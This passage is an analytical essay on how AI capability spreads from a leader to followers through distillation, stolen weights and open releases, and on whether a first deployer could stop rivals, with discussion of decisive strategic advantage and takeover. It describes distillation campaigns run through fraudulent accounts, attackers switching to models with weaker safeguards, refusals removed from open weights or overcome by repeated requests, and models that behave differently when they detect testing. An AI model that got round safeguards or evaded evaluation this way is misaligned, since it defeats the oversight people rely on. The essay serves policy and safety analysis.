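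Followers could automate research as well. If a follower's existing systems, though weaker than the leader's, doubled the pace of its efficiency gains, it would achieve in one year what used to take two. This would raise g from 3 to 9 and cut its lag from 2.1 years to about one. The leader would probably benefit more, since it has better AI researchers and more compute to run them on, but the follower only needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

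Secrecy would slow followers down. They have benefited from the leaders' published research, and if a leader's AI systems made most of its discoveries, fewer employees could take those discoveries to a rival. If g fell to 2 as a result, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 3.3 years. If it also doubled its compute every year, it would need 1.7 years.

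## How followers copy, steal or download the leader's capability

Keeping its methods secret protects a leader only from followers that have to work out those methods themselves. A follower can also get the capability from the finished system by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model, stealing the leader's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters), or downloading weights that someone has published. How much of the leader's safety work the follower also gets depends on which of these methods it uses.

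### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In outline:

1. The developer collects prompts for the tasks the student should learn, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards wrong or badly written answers.
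4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student learns from the grades. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A follower that distils a rival's model can get some of that model's skills without discovering how to train them, but the follower still needs a student model capable of learning them.

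In 2023, training on a leading model's answers looked like a severely limited way to copy its capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters considered about 70% of the models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style. They improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, and they remained much less factually accurate than ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from building a better base model, the model they start from, than from imitation.

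By January 2025, base models were much better, and DeepSeek got a different result. It used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. The one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen base model of the same size at length by trial and error, without R1's examples, the model solved only 47%. For a mid-sized model, copying a stronger model worked better than repeating the stronger model's training method.

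### Who is accused of distilling whom

DeepSeek distilled its own model in that experiment, but OpenAI has accused it of distilling OpenAI's models too, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee.

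The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

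Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. The last column of the table divides each total by the length of the period it covers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
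| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, collecting as many examples as DeepSeek used for its six student models would have taken less than seven hours. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes an earlier accusation, which attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

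Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. But the counts leave out transcripts that companies bought. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, a practice that is hard for a developer to detect because the original users may have been ordinary customers.

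Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond when a journalist asked about this. China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to "contain" Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

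Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since cheap copies compete with its products, and it supports export controls on chips, which it says distillation undermines. But on 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies also named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted capabilities from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Five of the six were among the seven that Anthropic accused. American developers have also used rivals' outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

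It is much less clear how far distillation explains the followers' progress. Anthropic claims that the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges reflects a company's effort but doesn't show how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the harvested examples. DeepSeek's comparison comes closest, but it used a fairly small student model and a teacher model whose developer was cooperating.

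### How fast distillation works, and who can prevent it

Collecting the data is quick. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Training and testing the student takes longer, but the follower avoids much of the research that went into the teacher.

A follower can only distil a model once it can get answers from it. Anthropic has not observed any attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, two models that it does not offer to the general public. If a leader used its first transformative AI only internally, that AI would be similarly hard to distil. But the leader would lose the income from selling access, and its staff could still leak what the system produced.

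Developers can also make a public model harder to copy. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, because a summary is less useful for training than the full reasoning. It also blocks suspicious requests and can require users to prove their identity. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, because of its stronger safeguards in that area. Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because it considered their safeguards weaker. When several developers have similar systems, a follower can choose the least protected one, so a single developer's precautions may only redirect the copying.

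### Whether the student inherits the teacher's safeguards

Some of a leader's safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that check requests and staff who can investigate and close suspicious accounts. A student model trained on the leader's outputs gets none of these. It can learn the safeguards that are part of the model's behaviour, such as refusing to help with an attack, if its training examples include them. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students gave less toxic answers after learning to imitate ChatGPT. But a follower that collects mostly programming and mathematics problems will get few refusals, and it may discard those as unhelpful.

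Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over when another company distils it without permission. In Anthropic's research, a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when its training examples contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model acquiring general reasoning ability, which it can apply to subjects missing from its examples. The distilled model's safety therefore depends mainly on the safeguards the follower adds, which may be extensive or minimal, as the mixed test results for GLM-5.2 suggest.

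A student may also inherit faults that nobody can see in the examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for one animal and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists picked up the same preference, though the lists never mentioned animals. The effect disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, so it is less of a concern when a follower distils a rival's model into its own than when a developer distils one of its own models into another.

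### Stolen and leaked weights

A training run may take months, but it ends with a set of files. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A follower that steals these files has the leader's capability as soon as it can run the model. It doesn't have to train the model itself, so the leader's advantage in compute and methods no longer delays it. It can also steal a system that the leader has never released, which is very hard to copy through distillation.

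A follower that steals the leader's model still needs enough chips to run it and engineers who can get it working without the leader's help. The follower does not get the training data or the methods for building the next version, so at first it stays at the level of the stolen model while the leader builds better ones. But if the stolen model can automate AI research, the follower could use it to develop a successor.

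*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the class of attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | an amateur | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | a professional looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
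| SL3 | a criminal group or an insider | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | a leading cyber power's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | a top cyber power's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited this conclusion and gave SL5 as an example of a protection that a company could not achieve by itself. A leader might therefore be able to keep out criminals and rival companies but not a determined state. A state is also more likely than a criminal group to have the chips to run a stolen frontier model at scale, so theft by a state is more likely to add another deployer.

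Weights can also leak without a sophisticated attack. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and Meta had no way to retrieve the copies. In March, researchers at Stanford University showed how easily someone with the weights could build on them. For less than $600, they made a model called Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, a form of distillation.

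A thief may take technical knowledge instead of weights. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year starting in 2022, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A follower could use such documents to build a better computing cluster but would still have to train a model, so this kind of theft shortens the lag without removing it.

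Criminals can also steal a customer's key to an AI service, which lets them use the model but not copy it. The provider can cancel the key at any time. Anthropic describes criminals who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Stolen weights contain everything the leader trained into the model, including any hidden flaws. If the leader succeeded in giving the model safe aims, the copy starts with those aims and the same tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But the thief can retrain the model and does not get the leader's filters, monitoring or experienced staff.

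Each thief who runs a stolen copy of the leader's model adds to the total risk. Suppose a flaw in the weights has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, in which case every copy fails. Suppose also that the leader has a separate 1% chance of causing one through its own mistakes in running the model, and that each thief, being less experienced, has a 5% chance. The leader alone then creates a risk of about 5%. Adding one thief raises the total to almost 10%, and adding ten raises it to 43%. The increase comes entirely from the thieves' own mistakes, and it would be larger if some of them also removed the model's safeguards.

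### Published weights

The leading American companies keep their most capable models closed, so the best open-weight models usually come from followers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Everybody else has to wait until one of these followers publishes a model with a given capability, and then needs only the time to download it and the hardware to run it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day of that period, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When they instead required the best estimate of its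 score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Both figures count from when the leading model moved ahead of the open one, not from when a closed model first reached the open model's level. A particular capability can therefore take longer than either figure to become freely available. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, about the same as GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

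Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low. The estimate leaves out models that leading companies have not released or that lack enough public test results, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91%, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of converting software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. The contrast is partly due to the high scores on the science questions, which leave little room for models to differ.

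In July 2026, UK AISI measured the lag in hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. Each model had five attempts per task. In simulated attacks on whole networks without active defenders, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

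AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to draw out their best performance. It cautioned that open models might not match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate, based on the newer GLM-5.3, of a six- to seven-month lag in hacking. The difference may be due to those jumps, a different choice of tests, or both.

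Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the tests used. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable on the short hacking tasks to a closed model released five months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests, according to Signal and Syntax. Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. They measure how long followers have recently taken to publish models that match ordinary commercial ones, which is weak evidence about how soon followers would match a first transformative AI, since its developer might not release it at all.

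### Why a release is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model can correct a mistake by adding a filter, excluding a user or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot delete their copies or see what they do with them. AISI therefore describes the release of a highly capable hacking model as creating an irreversible risk of misuse.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals that its developer trained into it, but users can remove them, usually with far less effort than the original training took. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when the testers repeated the request.

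Running an open model is also becoming cheap. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though some models got further than others. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. So the number of people who could deploy a given capability keeps growing after its first open release.

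Such models can already do some damage. Software companies often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users. In another study listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it did not rely on Z.ai for access. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. AISI points out that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

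Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies. A hospital or a small government can run an open model without sending its data abroad, and no supplier can raise the price or discontinue it. This competition limits the leading developer's power, which matters a great deal to people who fear one developer's dominance more than an accident. Cybersecurity defenders benefit too. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for cybersecurity investigations of nearly frontier quality.

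These benefits are large for models that can do only limited harm, and most open models so far have been of that kind. The argument for releasing a model openly is weaker if a single misuse could cause a disaster. Defenders would need to stop every serious attempt, and the developer could not withdraw the model if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Releasing the open version after the closed one gives defenders some time to prepare, but only if they have access to the closed one.

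### Comparing the routes

| | Distillation | Stolen weights | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the follower gets | some of the teacher's skills, in the follower's own model | an exact copy of the leader's model | an exact copy of the published model |
| What it still needs | a good base model, training compute and access to the teacher's answers | chips and engineers to run the model | hardware to run the model, or money to rent it |
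| Delay | the time to collect answers and train a student, once the teacher is available | almost none after the theft | recently about four to eight months behind the leading closed models |
| Safety work that comes along | only behaviour that appears in the examples | the leader's trained behaviour, until the thief changes it | the publisher's trained behaviour, until a user changes it |
| Effect on the number of deployers | adds developers that can already train large models | usually adds one, often a state | adds anyone with the hardware |
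| Their safety level | depends mainly on the follower | starts close to the leader's, then depends on the thief | differs from user to user, with no reliable minimum |

A capability can also spread by one route and then another. A follower might distil a closed model and then publish the resulting model's weights, which would make much of the leader's capability available to everybody even though the leader never released its own weights. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which all publish weights, are among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude.

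The number of deployers then depends on whichever capable follower is most willing to publish, as in the unilateralist's curse.

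## Whether the first deployer can stop the others

A follower that trains, copies, steals or downloads a dangerous system adds to the risk only if nobody stops it from using that system. The best argument that only the winner poses a risk is that the winner would stop the followers. On this view, the first transformative AI puts its owner so far ahead that the owner can halt every other project, so the second deployment never happens.

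Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *The free world must prevail*, from his series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine".

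### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom argues that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far ahead. At speeds in between, either could happen. For comparison, he looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the 20th century, and found that the follower succeeded between one month and five years after the leader.

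The change could be fast because AI that can do AI research helps to build its own successor. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, people working alone double a system's capability every 18 months, until the system contributes as much to the work as they do. If I is capability, set to 1 at that moment, then from there on

growth per month = k × I × (1 + I)

where k is ln 2 / 18. In the brackets, the 1 stands for the people's effort and the I for the system's. The other I is there because Bostrom assumes that a more capable system is easier to improve. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold within 18.

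A follower on the same path, six months behind, has a capability of about 0.8 when the leader's is 1. When the leader reaches 1,000, the follower has not yet reached 4. The lag is still six months, but the follower, once a close competitor, now has less than half a percent of the leader's capability.

This depends on improvement getting easier. If it stayed just as hard and the AI did all the work, growth would be exponential, and a follower six months behind would always have the same fraction of the leader's capability (a quarter, if capability doubled every three months). Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, but the assumption that improvement gets easier can't hold for long, because the equation gives infinite capability after 18 months.

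Kokotajlo (2019) argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals even if AI progress is gradual. He is responding to people who expect something like the Industrial Revolution, in which several leading nations kept each other in check. They say that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined, and that slightly weaker rivals would form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that if AI made all technology advance ten times as fast, a one-year lead would be worth ten years at the old pace. The leader also wouldn't have to out-invent everyone else, since it could use what others published and keep its own discoveries secret.

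*Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner might need a lead of many generations of AI to defeat its rivals. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a rival that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was a single generation behind. Even with a lead of many generations, the winner could lose it to theft at any time.

The first deployer's ability to stop the others also depends on its size. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to be overpowered by it. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the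 world's resources might end up with 90%. Leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller increase in productivity to match the world's militaries.

### What the winner has to do in the time it has

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably need one to two years to reach the same capability, and someone who stole the leader's system would need almost no time. Before rivals catch up, the leader has to trust its own system, use it to gain power, find the rival projects, and halt them or persuade them to stop.

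**Trust.** A system strong enough to stop every rival is also strong enough to cause the disaster that stopping them is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its system is less capable than the most capable one it could handle safely. When tests show that the system has passed that limit, the developer must hold back, which uses up its lead. The tests may also be misleading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

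The first deployer may not quickly gain the power to stop the others, because somebody has to build whatever its AI designs. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that countries are unlikely to convert AI advances quickly into military dominance. If strength depends on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, it can grow only as fast as factories can make them. Cyberattacks would be quicker, but they might not stop a large programme for long.

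A follower with nuclear weapons is the hardest to stop. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, for example with much better missile defences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, the winner could not safely force a nuclear power to do anything.

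The largest projects are easy to find at present because their data centres, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, are too big and give off too much heat to build underground easily. But projects will become easier to hide as training needs less compute, and a follower with stolen or downloaded weights doesn't have to train anything.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that much stronger countries often fail to impose their will, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The comparison somewhat overstates the winner's difficulty, because the winner only has to keep certain computers from running certain programs and doesn't have to install a new government. But it has to keep this up for as long as anyone else could build transformative AI. If the winner is a company, it also has no legal authority over its competitors.

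Persuading the others to stop could be easier than forcing them. According to Mateusz, most people who favour racing don't explain what the winner should do with its lead, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an exception. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain the lead and then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. This could persuade a government that mainly wants medicines and economic growth, but it is less likely to persuade one that wants to avoid depending on the coalition.

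AI would speed up some of these tasks more than others. The durations in the table are invented, but they show why this matters.

| Task | Ordinary pace | Technical work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure its own system is safe | 10 months | 1 month |
| Turn the system into power | 20 months | 2 months |
| Find rival projects | 6 months | 6 months |
| Halt or persuade them | 12 months | 12 months |
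| Total | 48 months | 21 months |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute arrives after about 25 months if efficiency triples each year, and after about 15 if it grows sixfold. The faster winner would be ready before the follower arrives at the slower rate of growth, but not at the higher one. Even if the technical work took no time, inspections and negotiations would still take 18 months, because they depend on how quickly governments act. The winner could save time by starting to look for rivals early, and it would save much more if other countries had already agreed to inspections.

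The first deployer also has to succeed at all four tasks. If it had an 80% chance at each, given success at the previous ones, it would have a 41% chance of stopping its rivals.

### Racing through a minefield

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described what he called the deployment problem, which faces a developer close to building AI that is extremely powerful and possibly dangerous. The developer may cause a catastrophe by hurrying, but waiting may let somebody less careful cause one. He compared this to racing through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers.

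Karnofsky doesn't rely on one developer dominating the world. He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers and governments will together be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by keeping them from deploying dangerous systems or by keeping those systems from doing catastrophic harm. A cautious leader would use its lead in several ways:

- **Alignment.** It makes its own systems safe, perhaps starting with limited ones, and then uses them to speed up safety research.
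- **Threat assessment.** It looks for dangerous behaviour and demonstrates it to others, so that they see the danger for themselves.
- **Selective sharing.** It gives safety techniques to everybody, but protects its weights and is careful about advertising what its systems can do, since impressive results might make rivals race harder.
- **Global monitoring.** Companies first commit themselves to tests for dangerous systems, governments turn the tests into regulations and treaties, and states watch for projects that evade them. In an emergency, they might use sanctions, cyberattacks or military force.

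He adds that cautious developers should deploy safe systems quickly once they are available, for example to find and fix security holes before a dangerous system can exploit them.

Only the last item on the list requires power over the followers. The others work by making the followers safer. Once a follower has lost the race, it no longer needs to cut corners to win, so it has less reason to refuse a safety method that the leader gives away, provided the method takes little money or effort to adopt and works on the follower's system.

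Karnofsky is not confident that this would happen. Even if safety took only about 10% more effort, he would worry that some of the many developers wouldn't make that effort. Competition law may also restrict cooperation between companies to avoid a race. And a developer can easily persuade itself that its own system is safer than its rivals', which would give it a convenient reason to deploy first.

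His plan also leaves less to do after the race. Tests, treaties and inspections take years to set up, so a leader that starts only once it has transformative AI will probably be too late.

### Rivals may act first

A state that expects to lose the race has no reason to wait until the winner is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They want states to turn this into an orderly form of deterrence, in which a worried state would start with spying and could escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. It would also make clear what might provoke it, above all a rival's attempt to fully automate AI research.

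If this worked, the race would stop before anyone won. If it worked only partly, it could shorten the lead. For example, an attack that delayed the leader by six months without affecting the followers would leave the leader six months less to stop them. A leader can sabotage followers too, so vulnerable data centres make it easier for a leader to halt its rivals but harder to keep its lead.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn those months into a huge gap. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections. Both replies can be right only if automated research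 is fast enough to widen a small lead into a decisive one but slow enough for the rival to notice and act.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the racing state spend resources on protection and reveal its intentions. That would slow the race but might not stop a state from winning it.

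*Against racing to AGI* predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous, because if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at the wrong building.

It is uncertain whether a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The race models, even those that account for the losers' safety, leave out this kind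 of war because it would not result from an AI system failing.

### The danger of having that much power

A winner that could shut down every other AI project could suppress much else. Mateusz warns that power might end up with a small group of officials and AI developers, corrupt them, and erode the democracy they had raced to protect. The winner could instead use its power narrowly. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group imagined an AI that prevented catastrophes and otherwise left human affairs alone. But everyone else would have to trust the winner to stop there. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia, and a state that isn't reassured has a reason to attack first.

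The prospect of such power also makes the race more dangerous. Losing to a rival that can dominate you is much worse than losing to one that can only outsell you. In the race models, this means higher enmity, which leads developers to take fewer precautions.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that the winner has the advantage only if it controls its AI. Rapid self-improvement could turn a short lead into a decisive one, but it would also leave people less time to notice that something had gone wrong. So the winner is most likely to lose control of its AI in the same cases where it is most likely to be able to stop the others.

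The winner must split the months of its lead between safety work and stopping its rivals, and it can seldom be sure how many months it has. Supporters of racing can answer that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to slow down, and that more advanced AI will help with safety research. This is a fair point about a leader that knows how far ahead it is.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was once the only country with a weapon that might have let it stop its main rival. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

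Spies shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design, which Soviet scientists followed closely for their first test. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them one or two years. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests.

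The Americans trusted the atomic bomb but were slow to turn it into military power. They had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a military committee concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe.

The United States also misjudged how much time it had. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the monopoly to last up to 20 years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. American officials learned of the test only afterward, when a weather plane collected radioactive dust.

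Persuasion failed as well. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people wanted to use force. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for preventive strikes. But Americans had just come out of a world war, and few of their leaders were willing to start another and kill huge numbers of civilians to prevent a threat that seemed years away.

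Participants in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether the nuclear monopoly gave the United States a decisive advantage that it chose not to use. One thought the country could have dominated the world by attacking at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by taking the rest of Europe. The small size of the American stockpile supports the second view, at least for the first few years.

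The American case shows that a four-year lead can be too short to stop a rival, even for the richest country in the world. But AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make stopping rivals either easier or harder. An atomic bomb doesn't help to design better bombs or search for enemy laboratories, while advanced AI might help with all four of the winner's tasks. It might also let the winner disable a rival's computers without killing anyone, which would remove much of the reluctance that restrained the Americans.

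Other differences favour the follower. Fuchs could pass on a design but not the plutonium, whereas a model's weights are the finished system. A nuclear weapon is used only if its owner decides to use it, so other states can deter its use by threatening retaliation. Such threats don't help if the danger is that the follower's AI escapes its owner's control.

### When the winner's risk is nearly all of it

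How much a winner-only model misses depends on three probabilities. Let s be the winner's safety level, q the chance that it stops all the others in time, and r the chance that their deployments cause a disaster if it doesn't. Then

total risk = (1 − s) + s × (1 − q) × r

The first term is the winner-only risk, and the second is what the model leaves out. The table compares the leader from the worked example with a much more careful one. In both cases, the follower is the one from that example and has a 97% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys.

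| Winner's own risk | Total if q = 100% | q = 90% | q = 50% | q = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 70% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 51% | 97% |

With the reckless winner, the winner-only figure is close to the total risk even if one in ten attempts to stop the follower fails. With the careful winner, the same failure rate makes the total nearly three times the winner-only figure. For the follower to add less than a tenth of the winner's own risk, the reckless winner would have to stop it about 79% of the time, and the careful winner about 99.5% of the time.

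The formula assumes that stopping the others is harmless. If stopping them might start a war, the total must include that risk even when q is 100%. The winner's risk alone is therefore a fair approximation of the total when the winner can almost certainly stop everyone else safely before they deploy, or when its own system is so dangerous that the others would add little to the total.

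## What many coexisting systems do to total risk

The winner may be able to limit the harm that followers' systems do even if it can't stop the followers from deploying them. For example, a criminal who uses a follower's model to attack a power company will fail if the company has already fixed the weakness that the attack relies on. The risk from a follower therefore depends on how well potential targets are defended as well as on how careful the follower is.

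Let p be the chance that a follower's system fails badly or that somebody misuses it, and c the chance that defences contain the result. Then

effective risk = p × (1 − c)

With p = 20% and c = 75%, the effective risk is 5%, the same as for a follower with p = 5% and no defences against it.

Defences, like the systems themselves, can fail independently or for a shared reason. Suppose a hundred followers each have p = 5% and c = 80%, for an effective risk of 1% each. If the defences succeed or fail independently against each attack, the total risk is 63%. But if they have an 80% chance of working against every attack of this type and a 20% chance of working against none, the total cannot exceed 20%, however many followers there are.

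### Time to prepare

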